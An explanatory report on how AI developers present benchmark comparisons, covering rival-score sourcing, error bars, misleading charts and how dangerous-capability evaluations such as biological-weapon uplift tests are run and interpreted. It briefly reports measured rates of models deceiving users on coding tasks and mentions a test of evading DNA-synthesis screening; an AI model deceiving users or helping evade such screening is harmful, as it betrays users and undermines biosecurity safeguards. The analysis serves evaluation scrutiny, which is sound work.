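|---|---|---|
| Google | The rival developer's self-reported score | Leaderboards or Google's own runs for named benchmarks |
| Meta, April 2026 | The higher of the self-reported score and Meta's own run | For coding and agent tests, the self-reported score, or Meta's run if there is none |
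| Meta, September 2026 | The highest comparable score from Meta's runs, official leaderboards or self-reports | The leaderboard for DeepSWE |
| Anthropic | Published results or public leaderboards | Anthropic's own runs "in some cases" |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | No general rule | Footnotes on some benchmarks |

Google used the same default rule for Deep Think in February, and Google DeepMind (2026) repeated it for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in March. Google prefers scores at a rival's maximum reasoning setting and uses the best available result if no such score is available. A reader can check fairly easily whether Google followed the rule, because most of the scores should also appear in the rival's own documents.

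The exceptions cover many rows. For Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, Google took rivals' scores on several benchmarks from leaderboards, including every rival's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Google itself tested GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of scientific charts, Claude Opus 4.7 on a test of questions about images, and every model on a test of long inputs.

Meta's April rule was the most generous to rivals. Meta printed whichever was higher, the score reported by the rival's developer or the one Meta measured itself. Where tool use could differ, Meta also tried to give each model the tool setup that helped it most. On ScreenSpot-Pro, for example, Meta's own model and Gemini had a tool for cropping images, while GPT had a Python interpreter.

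The exception for coding and agent tests removes this protection where the harness can affect scores most. If the rival's developer had published a score, Meta used it even if Meta's own run might have produced a higher one. Otherwise, the rival's score came from a setup that Meta had not tuned for that model.

Meta's September rule seems broader. According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), Meta chose the highest comparable result from its own tests, official leaderboards and self-reports, and again warned that it had tested other companies' models on a best-effort basis. A developer that interprets "comparable" loosely could pick a high score from an easier version of the test, while one that interprets it strictly could exclude a rival's best result.

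Anthropic's rule gives the company more freedom because it does not list the cases in which Anthropic will run a rival's model itself. In the Fable 5.1 card, many of these cases are in the life sciences, where Anthropic tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with network access at least as permissive as Claude's. It did not run private benchmarks, such as LatchBio's, on the rivals. Anthropic's experts developed many of the other tests, so on those the company wrote the questions and tested the rivals against a model it sells. On organic chemistry, Mythos 5.1 scored 69.2%, compared with 45.9% for Gemini and 43.2% for Sol. Those gaps are too large to be due to chance, but outsiders cannot check how well the questions or settings suited the rivals.

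### What OpenAI does in practice

OpenAI gives no general rule for where rivals' scores come from, so readers have to work out its practice from the footnotes and from scores that match those in other documents. The scores in the Astra table come from several sources.

| Benchmark | Apparent source of the Claude scores | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Anthropic | All three scores match Anthropic's card |
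| BenchCAD | Anthropic | Matching scores and a footnote |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Anthropic for Fable 5.1, public leaderboard for Fable 5 and Opus 5 | Matching scores |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | The benchmark's creators | Footnote |
| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI's own run | Footnote |

On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI lists Fable 5 at 21.4%, the leaderboard's figure, although Anthropic had measured 24.7%. For Opus 5, the leaderboard's 30.0% is one point higher than Anthropic's score. Mixing scores from different sources does not consistently favor OpenAI, but it makes Fable 5.1's gain over Fable 5 look 3.3 points larger than it does in Anthropic's table.

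OpenAI and Anthropic also quote each other's results on BenchCAD. Anthropic tests Claude on 1,000 of the 17,900 files and compares the result with OpenAI's score for Sol on all of them. OpenAI compares its own scores on the full set with Anthropic's scores for Claude on the 1,000 files. Anthropic has found that scores on the smaller set predict full-set scores to within about one point, so the choice of files cannot explain much of Astra's 11.6-point lead over Fable 5.1. The two companies may still have used different tools and prompts.

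OpenAI has also changed some rival scores since the launch. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, it first listed Fable 5.1 at 55.8%, Opus 5 at 52.3%, Fable 5 at 42.0% and Sol at 37.3%. Vellum, a software company, reproduced that row in its review, and Marie recognized all four numbers from Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic had taken Sol's score from the public leaderboard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* post now lists Fable 5 at 44.5%, which matches the leaderboard, and Opus 5 at 52.6%, which matches neither the leaderboard nor Anthropic's card. None of the footnotes explains the change. It raises both rivals' scores slightly, but people who quoted the table on different days may disagree about what OpenAI reported.

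### DeepSWE in the four September launches

In separate tests on DeepSWE v1.1, the week's new models scored 67.4% (Fable 5.1), 73.7% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 75.4% (Muse Spark 1.3) and 74.1% (Astra).

Anthropic averaged five runs for Fable 5.1 and does not name the harness in its section on the benchmark. Meta ran Muse Spark at maximum effort in mini-SWE-agent, the leaderboard's harness. OpenAI reported Astra's best result across effort levels. Google's score is close to the 74% that the leaderboard listed for Gemini on September 4.

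Google and Meta both took their rivals' scores from the leaderboard, which the company Datacurve maintains, and OpenAI's scores for its rivals are close to those on the leaderboard. Even so, the three companies printed slightly different scores for the same models.

| Model | Google's table | Meta's table | OpenAI's table | Leaderboard, September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74% |
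| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | Not included | 73.8% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 73.0% | 72.7% | 73% |

Meta seems to have copied whole percentages and added a decimal place. Google may have done the same with its 74.0% for Opus 5, which Vellum lists from the launch table. The difference is small, but the order of two models depends on it. Opus 5 leads Gemini by 0.3 points in Google's table and trails it by 0.1 in OpenAI's. With four attempts at each of 113 tasks, or 452 attempts, a 0.3-point lead represents about one successful attempt.

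OpenAI copied Fable 5.1's score from Anthropic's system card into its table. The table lists a higher score for the older Fable 5, which may have come from the leaderboard, as the neighboring scores probably did. If so, some of the apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could be due to the different setups used to test them.

Muse Spark's first place is also uncertain. Meta used the leaderboard's harness, which makes the comparison fairer than most, but it could have used different machines or time limits. Tenten found no entry for the model on the leaderboard two days after the launch, so Datacurve had not confirmed that Muse Spark was ahead.

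### Why Opus 5 has several scores on OSWorld 2.0

The disagreement over OSWorld 2.0 fairly clearly comes from differences between versions of the benchmark. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on the August version of the 108 tasks. It added later corrections by the benchmark's creators and further fixes to the task setup and grading that Anthropic had reported to them. Opus 5 scored 75.4% with credit for partly finished work and 39.6% when only finished tasks counted. Anthropic warned that these results are not comparable with those from earlier versions. Zeeb says this is why Anthropic's launch table has no competitor's score for OSWorld.

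Marie found in Google's methodology that Google copied the 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement. Google placed it beside 59.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparison is fair only if Google tested Gemini on the same corrected tasks. If it used an earlier version of the tasks, the 16.4-point gap exaggerates Gemini's weakness.

OpenAI reports a score of 70.2% for Opus 5 instead of Anthropic's own figure. The score comes from the benchmark's creators, who tested the Claude models on the offline tasks with the official settings. OpenAI states in a footnote that it did not use Anthropic's modified tasks and grading.

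Meta's 68.3% is harder to trace. Meta lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.7% in the same row, almost exactly the 62.6% that OpenAI reported in July, before the August tasks came out. This suggests Meta's row uses the earlier tasks, though two similar scores are weak evidence.

The version of the tasks matters for Meta's comparison. When only finished tasks count, Muse Spark beats Opus 5 by 32.0% to 31.4%. Anthropic's 39.6% for Opus 5 is 8.2 points higher than Meta's figure, or about nine tasks. Putting Anthropic's figure in Meta's table wouldn't give a fair comparison, because Muse Spark might also do better on the corrected tasks. But a lead of 0.6 points is a poor basis for choosing between the models when revisions to the test may have raised Opus 5's score by about eight points.

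### Why AutomationBench scores almost doubled

The AutomationBench gap is even larger, and it affects both rivals in Meta's table.

| Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Anthropic took the rivals' scores from the leaderboard run by Zapier, which created the test. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* explains that official scores come from a private set of tasks, and that a model passes a task only if it meets every requirement. In one example, a model has to update the right sales record, email two teams with the correct details and avoid notifying three others, and it fails if it misses any one of these six checks.

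Zapier also publishes 600 tasks for research, and it made the private ones harder. IntuitionLabs' *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide* (2026) describes the version in Meta's suite as 600 workflows, which matches the public set. Meta therefore most likely reported results on the easier tasks. Developers can also study the public tasks, but not the private ones, while they build a model.

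A different scoring method could produce a gap of the same size. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of the benchmark on 657 of Zapier's private tasks and reports the share of objectives a model completes without breaking any rules. Claude Fable 5 scored 48.6% this way and 17.1% on Zapier's pass-or-fail leaderboard, though safety filters may account for part of the difference. Meta's scores are similar to Artificial Analysis's, but Meta's number of tasks fits the public set better.

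Either explanation is more plausible than Meta or Anthropic having handled Opus 5 unusually well or badly, because Sol's score rose by even more. Both tables also put Opus 5 ahead of Sol, although its lead shrinks from 7.3 points to 3.6. Readers can reasonably compare scores within each table, but they can't conclude from Muse Spark's 49.6% in Meta's table and Fable 5.1's 31.4% in Anthropic's that Muse Spark is far better at business workflows.

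### How picking the best result tilts a comparison

Even when everyone uses the same tasks, a developer can try more configurations of its own model than of a rival's. If it tests five effort levels or prompts and reports the best result, but copies a single published score for the rival, some of its model's advantage comes from chance.

Suppose that a model is equally good in every configuration and that its measured scores vary around the same average with a spread (standard deviation) of 2 points. For two independent results, the higher one is their average plus half the gap between them. If the variation follows a normal curve, the average gap is 2s/√π, where s is the spread. The higher result is therefore too high by s/√π on average, or about 1.1 points. For k configurations, the average excess is:

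s × ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

The integral runs over all values of x, φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ is the share of the curve below x. With a spread of 2 points, this gives:

| Configurations tried | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 1.7 points |
| 4 | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |

A developer that reports its best of five configurations and copies one score for an equally good rival will show an average lead of 2.3 points. If it reports the better of two results for the rival, as Meta's April rule allowed, the average lead falls to 1.2 points.

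The chance of finishing first doesn't depend on the spread. If a developer has five of six equally good results and a rival has the other, each result has the same chance of being the highest, so the developer finishes first five times out of six. If the rival has two results, the developer finishes first five times out of seven, or 71% of the time.

The calculation probably overstates the effect for carefully repeated tests. Averaging four runs of each configuration halves both the spread and the excess. Anthropic's standard error on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was between 1.6 and 2 points after at least ten trials per task, but part of that error comes from the choice of tasks. All configurations attempt the same tasks, so a developer cannot gain from that part by picking the best configuration. Some configurations are also really better than others, and customers can use them too.

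At least sometimes, OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level for rivals too. On FrontierCode, it lists Fable 5.1 at 50.9%, the model's score at medium effort. But FrontierCode penalizes changes outside the task, and OpenAI gave Astra extra help by instructing it to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity. OpenAI says the instruction resembles one in its Codex product and wasn't optimized for the test.

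Anthropic had found that a similar instruction reduced Fable 5.1's unwanted edits, but it reported scores from the official evaluation, which did not include the instruction. In OpenAI's table, Astra leads Fable 5.1 on the larger set of FrontierCode tasks, 64.5% to 63.6%. Readers cannot tell whether Astra would still lead if both models had the instruction, or if neither did. OpenAI disclosed the instruction in a footnote. Even with the instruction, Astra scored slightly below the older Fable 5.

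Meta's launch table was unbalanced in a different way, because it compared Opus 5 with a mode of Muse Spark 1.3 that customers could not yet buy. The table showed Muse Spark at maximum effort, a setting that Meta was still holding back for safety tests, as TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* pointed out. On OSWorld 2.0, that setting scored 66.9% and the one customers could use at launch scored 57.2%, according to IntuitionLabs. Meta later described the maximum setting as available.

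### Is it wrong to copy a rival's score?

Marie disagrees that a company should test every model in its own table to be sure the conditions match, and the September cases mostly support his position. Quoting a competitor's published score can be fairer than running its product in an unfamiliar setup, provided the company names its source and uses the same test. A new run also gives the company another chance to disadvantage the competitor, intentionally or not.

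Meta copied the rivals' scores in its DeepSWE row from an outside leaderboard, which was reasonable because it used the leaderboard's harness for its own model. A commenter on Tenten's article objects that a developer's run and a leaderboard's run are different measurements, because the developer chooses the harness and the rules for retrying. Meta had given up the choice of harness, which is the more important of the two. The remaining differences could still decide a lead of 1.4 points, but they probably wouldn't explain a lead of 15.

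Google's OSWorld row is a weaker case because Anthropic had warned about the revised tasks. Google could have asked the benchmark's creators for a score on matching tasks, like the one OpenAI used, or tested Opus 5 itself. If neither was possible in the day between the two launches, Google could have explained the problem in a note beside the 75.4%.

Running a rival's model again is most useful when no published score exists or when the test depends on a grader that has changed. The developer could print its own result beside any score the rival has reported, much as Anthropic gave both its own score and the leaderboard's for Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. For HealthBench Professional, printing both would have shown readers that Astra's lead over Fable 5 depends largely on which company tested Fable 5.

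## Charts, error bars and claims of being best

When a developer bolds a score in a comparison table, shows it as a taller bar in a chart or calls a model "state of the art", readers see a ranking, even if the gap between two models is smaller than the chance variation in their scores.

### Bold type, decimals and axes

Anthropic prints the best score in each row of its summary tables in bold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this common practice in the industry and notes that developers do not necessarily check whether the best score is significantly higher. Bold type makes a large lead and a tiny one look the same. In the Fable 5 card, Mythos 5 leads on RiemannBench by 12 points. It also leads on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, but only by about one problem (28.6% to GPT-5.5's 27.1%).

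Decimal places can suggest more precision than a test has. For ArXivMath, a set of 49 questions from recent mathematics papers, Anthropic reports 91.33% for Mythos 5.1 and 86.73% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model attempted every question four times, so one answer is worth about half a point and the gap is nine answers out of 196. Rounding to whole numbers can also distort a gap. The same card's summary table shows Fable 5.1 four points ahead of Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 56% to 52%, but the unrounded lead is 3.5 points.

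A chart exaggerates small differences if its axis does not start at the lowest possible score. In its automated audits, Anthropic rates models from 1 to 10 on traits such as apparent wellbeing. Mythos 5.1 scored 6.83 on that trait and Opus 5 scored 7.15. Opus 5's bar would be about 5% taller than Mythos 5.1's on an axis that starts at 1, but about twice as tall on one that starts at 6.5. In the caption to the September chart, Anthropic warned that the shortened axes magnify the differences. In the June caption, it mentioned only that the axis often stopped below 10.

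Many of Anthropic's charts also plot scores against cost on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the cost takes up the same width. This lets cheap and expensive settings fit on one chart, but it makes their costs look closer than they are. Developers usually give their new model a strong color and leave the others gray or white, so readers notice the new model first whatever its rank.

### The GPT-5 launch charts

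OpenAI made a cruder mistake in its GPT-5 launch livestream on August 7, 2025. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that the bars on a slide comparing SWE-bench Verified scores did not match their labels. Another slide, on how often the models deceived users, had a similar problem.

| Slide and model | Label | Bar in the livestream | What OpenAI corrected |
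|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, GPT-5 without thinking | 52.8% | Taller than o3's | Bar heights |
| SWE-bench, o3 | 69.1% | Same height as GPT-4o's | Bar heights |
| SWE-bench, GPT-4o | 30.8% | Same height as o3's | Bar heights |
| Coding deception, GPT-5 | 50.0% | About a third of o3's height | Label, to 16.5% |
| Coding deception, o3 | 47.4% | About three times GPT-5's height | Nothing |

With thinking, GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so its bar should have been about 8% taller than o3's. If OpenAI drew o3's bar at the height that matched GPT-4o's score, GPT-5's bar looked about 2.4 times as tall as o3's.

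The deception slide had the correct bars but the wrong label for GPT-5. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* notes that the corrected figure of 16.5% fits the original bar heights. The wrong label made GPT-5 look slightly worse than o3, when it had done much better. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports the opposite, that the charts made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was.

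OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the company had "screwed up the bar charts in the livestream overnight" and had put wrong numbers on another slide. One error made GPT-5 look better and the other made it look worse, so carelessness is more likely than intent. OpenAI replaced the charts on its website, but the uncorrected video was still on YouTube when PC Gamer published its article.

### The standard error of a score

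An accurate chart can still mislead if a model's lead is due to chance. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and a model would score a little higher or lower on another set of the same kind. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. When every answer is either right or wrong, it is:

√(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score and contains the model's true average about 95% of the time.

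Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The standard error is √(0.941 × 0.059 / 198), or about 1.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 91% to 97%. If a rival scored 94.3%, its 0.2-point lead would amount to less than half a question, which is too little to show which model was better. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic called the benchmark saturated and said it planned to stop reporting it.

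The gap between two models' scores has a larger standard error than either score, because chance affects both. If A and B are the standard errors of the two scores, the standard error of the gap is √(A² + B²). On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%. Their standard errors are up to 3.4 and 3.9 points, so the standard error of the gap is up to about 5.2 points, which is larger than the 4.6-point lead. With that standard error, the 95% interval runs from a 5.7-point lead for GPT-5.5 to a 14.9-point lead for Mythos 5. This interval does not account for the two models' use of different harnesses.

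The calculation relies on Miller's assumption that the tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool. The larger error is the relevant one for customers, who will give the model other tasks. A developer could object that nobody drew the tasks at random, and that its table only shows which model did better on these 89. Only the variation between runs matters for that narrower claim.

### What repeated runs can remove

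Anthropic gave Mythos 5 five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, which is why 5.2 points is an upper limit. Extra attempts reduce the luck within a task, such as whether the model happens to start with a bad approach. They cannot reduce the luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. Miller separates the two sources. The variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, is:

(V + W/K) / n

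V measures how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task, W is the average variance between attempts at the same task, and K is the number of attempts. A larger K shrinks only the second term.

In Miller's example, the chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%, so the variance between tasks (V) is 1/12 and the average variance within a task (W) is 1/6. Five attempts at each task would cut the standard error by 32%, and even unlimited attempts would cut it by only 42%. If both models had five attempts and Terminal-Bench followed the same pattern, the standard error of the gap would fall from 5.2 points to about 3.6. A lead of 4.6 points could still easily be due to chance.

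Counting all 445 trials as separate questions gives a much smaller error. If GPT-5.5 also had 445 trials, the standard error of the gap would drop to 2.3 points, and Mythos 5's lead would narrowly pass the usual test of statistical significance, which requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. Miller warns against this shortcut. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so five attempts at one task provide less evidence than single attempts at five tasks.

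Anthropic may have used the shortcut for Terminal-Bench 4.0. The standard errors it reports, 1.6 to 2 points, match what the formula gives for 990 or 660 independent trials, although the benchmark has only 66 tasks. It reports standard errors about twice as large for Terminal-Bench-Science, with a similar number of trials. It explains that any given model solves two-thirds of the Terminal-Bench-Science tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. Running each task more times would therefore reduce the uncertainty only slightly.

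Error bars are also too small if they ignore that some questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this using results from Anthropic models, the standard error tripled. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages, it almost doubled.

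A developer could also make answers less random by lowering the model's temperature, but Miller advises against this. In one of his examples, a model answering true-or-false questions at zero temperature always gives the same answer to a given question. This removes the variation between attempts but triples the variation between questions, so the total is the same as for a single attempt at the normal temperature.

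### Comparing two models task by task

If a benchmark happens to contain unusually hard tasks, both models will score lower, and the gap between them will change less than either score. A developer can take advantage of this by calculating the difference on each task and then the standard error of those differences. Miller calls this a paired analysis and gives a formula for it:

√(A² + B² − 2rAB)

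The new term, r, is the correlation between the two models' results. It is 0 if one model's success on a task doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if their results rise and fall together exactly. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 gap from 5.2 points to 3.7. Mythos 5's lead would be significant only if the correlation were above about 0.8, before counting the benefit of repeated runs.

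The standard error of the gap between two models depends on how often they disagree. Suppose one model solves 78 of 89 tasks and another solves 74, with one attempt per task. If the first model solves five tasks that the second fails, and the second solves one that the first fails, the gap of 4.5 points has a standard error of 2.7 points. If those counts are 12 and eight instead, the gap is the same but its standard error is 5.0 points.

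Readers cannot do this calculation from a launch table, which has only averages. Anthropic's section on FrontierSWE v2, a set of 34 very long engineering tasks, gives a little more. Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 and Opus 5 scored 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1. From the averages alone, the gap of 0.05 could easily be chance, since its standard error could be as high as 0.12. But the section also reports that Fable 5.1 had the best result on 22 of the 33 tasks that every model completed with a valid score. If Fable 5.1 were only as good as Opus 5, it would beat Opus 5 on at least that many tasks about 4% of the time. This is decent evidence that Fable 5.1 is better at such work.

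### A lead too large to be chance

On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%. The Fable 5.1 card confirms both figures, each from ten trials on 70 tasks, and gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for every model. If both models have a standard error of 4.5 points, the 27.9-point gap has a standard error of 6.4 points and a 95% interval of 15 to 40 points. Fable 5.1 is almost certainly better at this kind of task. Anthropic ran both models in the same harness at maximum effort, so the setup probably doesn't explain the gap either.

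Readers could have reached this conclusion without the reported errors. With 70 tasks, the basic formula gives a standard error of at most 7.9 points for the gap, which is less than a third of the gap.

Fable 5.1's 3.5-point lead over Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is much weaker evidence. The lead has a standard error of about 2.3 points, or more if Anthropic's error figures for that benchmark are too small.

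### How often developers print the error

In 2024, Miller found error bars "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests. Meta's report on Llama 3 was an exception, with confidence intervals for some benchmarks. Miller thought some of these were too wide, because Meta had used a formula meant for right-or-wrong answers on tests that give partial credit. The intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow, because Meta had treated questions about the same passage as unrelated.

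Miller, who works at Anthropic, proposed the format behind much of the current advice. In this format, a report gives the number of questions in each test and puts the standard error in parentheses under each score. If the report compares models, it adds a second table with the differences, their paired standard errors and the correlations.

Developers have not adopted this for their main tables. The count below covers four documents from 2026: OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, two system cards, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page with the model's comparison table.

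| Comparison table | Rows of scores | Rows with a standard error or interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 launch post | 5 | 0 |
| Fable 5 system card | 26 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 system card | 14 | 0 |
| Fable 5.2 product page | 15 | 0 |

The company where Miller works leaves the errors out of its most visible tables, but four tables from two companies are too few to estimate a rate for the whole industry.

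Anthropic does report errors later in its cards. The standard errors for Terminal-Bench-Science are five pages after the summary table, and the model welfare charts have 95% confidence intervals. The DeepSearchQA table in the Fable 5 card reports that Mythos 5 answered 87.0% of 900 research questions fully correctly, "±2.2%". Anthropic does not say there what the ± means. The standard error for that score on 900 questions is 1.1 points, so 2.2 is almost certainly half the width of a 95% interval. In the Terminal-Bench-Science section, Anthropic uses ± for one standard error. A reader who assumed the sign meant the same thing in both places would misjudge the uncertainty of one result by a factor of about two.

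Academic authors have to be more explicit. The checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), a research paper, covers whether the main results have error bars, what variation the bars include, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. It also includes a warning against symmetrical bars that extend into impossible values, which can happen when scores are close to 100%.

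Standard errors can give false reassurance because they cover only chance. This is the best argument for leaving them out of a launch table, but it is a reason to print the test settings as well. In the GPT-5.4 table, the new model scores 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified and GPT-5.3-Codex scores 74.0%. According to a footnote, OpenAI had previously reported 64.7% for the older model, and the score rose when a new setting preserved the full resolution of the screenshots. The setting added 9.3 points, far more than the new model did, and a standard error would not have reflected that effect. A column for the number of questions would also take very little space.

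### "State-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks"

Anthropic's launch post applies this phrase to Fable 5. In the system card's summary table, Fable 5 or Mythos 5 has the best score in 24 of 26 rows, so "nearly all" fairly describes the two models together. The older Mythos Preview leads in the other two rows, by 0.2 and 0.4 points. But the post's sentence is about Fable 5, which has no score in 15 of the 26 rows. In the remaining 11, Fable 5 scores higher than every model from another company that has a score, though its lead on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is only 0.9 points.

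Counting wins also gives a narrow lead the same weight as a wide one. Miller gives an example with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought wins two of three benchmarks, and its margins are slightly larger than Galleon's margin on the third. In a paired analysis, only Galleon's win is statistically significant, because the benchmark it won has many more questions.

OpenAI claimed in *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) that GPT-5 was "state-of-the-art (SOTA) across key coding benchmarks", and cited its 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. That score was only 0.4 points above Claude Opus 4.1's, and the standard error of the gap would have been up to about 2.7 points even if OpenAI had run all 500 tasks. OpenAI could accurately have described GPT-5 as "among the best". In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI also wrote that the model scored "significantly higher than any previous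 model" on HealthBench. The text of the post does not include the statistical test that a statistician would expect behind the word "significantly".

Other phrases are harder to check. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 "sets a new standard" on coding, knowledge work and long tasks. Without a named benchmark or rival, readers cannot tell what result would contradict the claim. "Our most capable model" is a more modest claim than it sounds, because it compares the model only with the company's other models.

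Anthropic was more specific about Fable 5.2, which it says "sets a new bar in coding and the sciences". The claim doesn't cover business workflows, where Gemini 4 Carbon leads on AutomationBench by 2.5 points. Fable 5.2 comes first in both coding rows and on Terminal-Bench-Science. But it leads GPT-6 Astra on FrontierSWE v2 by 4.4 points, and the standard error of that lead could be as high as 11. On Terminal-Bench-Science it leads by 6.5 points, with a standard error of 5 to 6.4 if the errors are about the same size as they were for Fable 5.1. Three first places make the claim more believable than one would, but Anthropic would need to publish results for each task to show that the leads over Astra are more than chance.

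## How tests for dangerous capabilities are reported

A developer benefits from a low score on a test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a low score supports the conclusion that the model is below a risk threshold. Running the test carelessly, with poor prompts or too little time, makes the model look safer than it is. On a programming benchmark, where a high score helps sell the model, carelessness makes the developer's product look worse.

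A low score is reassuring only if the test drew out the model's full ability, which testers call elicitation. They give the model tools, long time limits and skilled users. They also often test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal would look like a lack of ability. A high score is easier to interpret because, unless the answers leaked, the model has at least that much ability.

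### From a threat to a decision

A developer starts with a threat and chooses a test relevant to it. To make a decision based on the score, the developer also needs a threshold and a comparison point, usually the performance of human experts. The Fable 5 card includes all of these for a test of virology questions with images.

| Step | Virology test in the Fable 5 card |
|---|---|
| Threat | Someone with basic scientific training makes a known biological weapon |
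| Version tested | An earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5 |
| Score | 0.56 |
| Comparison point | Human experts averaged 0.221 |
| Threshold for this test | The experts' average |
| Decision | Treat the model as having the dangerous ability and add safeguards |

Readers must take two of these steps partly on trust. Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, though it expects their risk-relevant abilities to be similar. Answering questions about virology is also much easier than making a weapon, so no single test can settle the decision. Anthropic's specialists write up all the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a company official, makes the final decision.

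### The biology conclusions for Mythos 5

Anthropic uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

The automated tests for CB-1 gave mixed results. Mythos 5 scored far above the experts on the virology questions. On two long planning tasks, it scored 0.91 and 0.77, against a threshold of 0.80. On a test of evading the screening of synthetic DNA orders, it succeeded for 2 of 10 targets, short of the 10 required for the lower of two levels of concern. Anthropic still treated the model as CB-1, because it had not ruled out this level for earlier models and would have needed compelling evidence to rule it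 out for a stronger one. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2025. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* recounts that OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra protections because it could not rule out that they would help someone make biological weapons.

For CB-2, by contrast, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the threshold but had not crossed it. It called this judgment much less clear than for previous models.

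The test that pointed most strongly toward CB-2 was an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them experts in plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan, using Mythos 5, how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three non-expert teams produced better plans than every expert team. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

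This result is striking, but it comes from only six teams. If all six were equally good, non-experts would take the top two places one time in five. There was also no group without the model, so the size of the gap between experts and non-experts without it is unknown. Anthropic's chemistry trial did include such a group, and compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet.

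Two automated tests also pointed toward CB-2. In one, the model had to analyze and design genetic sequences. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had previously given this test to 57 skilled people, and Mythos 5's average score was above the 75th percentile of theirs, the first of Anthropic's two thresholds. In the other, Mythos 5 predicted which altered versions of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. It beat a specialized biology model, as has every Claude model tested since Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic describes success on these tests as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents, so passing them doesn't settle whether Mythos 5 reached CB-2, though failing would have been good evidence that it hadn't.

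The conclusion therefore rests on expert judgment. Specialists who probed the model for dangerous help called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have hired a consultant to do. But they rarely found its ideas new. It also showed poor strategic judgment, and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic considers these two weaknesses the main reasons Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2. It adds that models usually do worse in real work than on tests, and that getting the best results from them takes a lot of scientific and technical skill. The need for skill is less reassuring for CB-2 than for CB-1, since a well-resourced team could hire people who have it.

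Anthropic reports most of these expert opinions in words, so readers can't tell how many of the specialists shared each view. It gives a threshold for each automated test but does not explain which combination of results would have put the model over CB-2.

The label "below CB-2" omits much of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5. Anthropic also thinks the model can probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. It restricted advanced biology work in the public Fable 5 for this reason, and it rates the remaining risk as low but higher than for any previous model.

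Scores have also become much less useful in Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate AI research. The company used to give each model a set of research tasks, and a failure was evidence that the model was below the threshold. Mythos 5 passed the highest human-based mark on all but one of them. Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on whether its general ability is rising faster than the earlier trend. One of the old tasks was also faulty because its runs had used different processors. When Anthropic repeated the runs with the processor held constant, Mythos Preview's measured speedup rose from 42 times to 61 times. The fault had made most of the affected models look less capable than they were, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a risk test.

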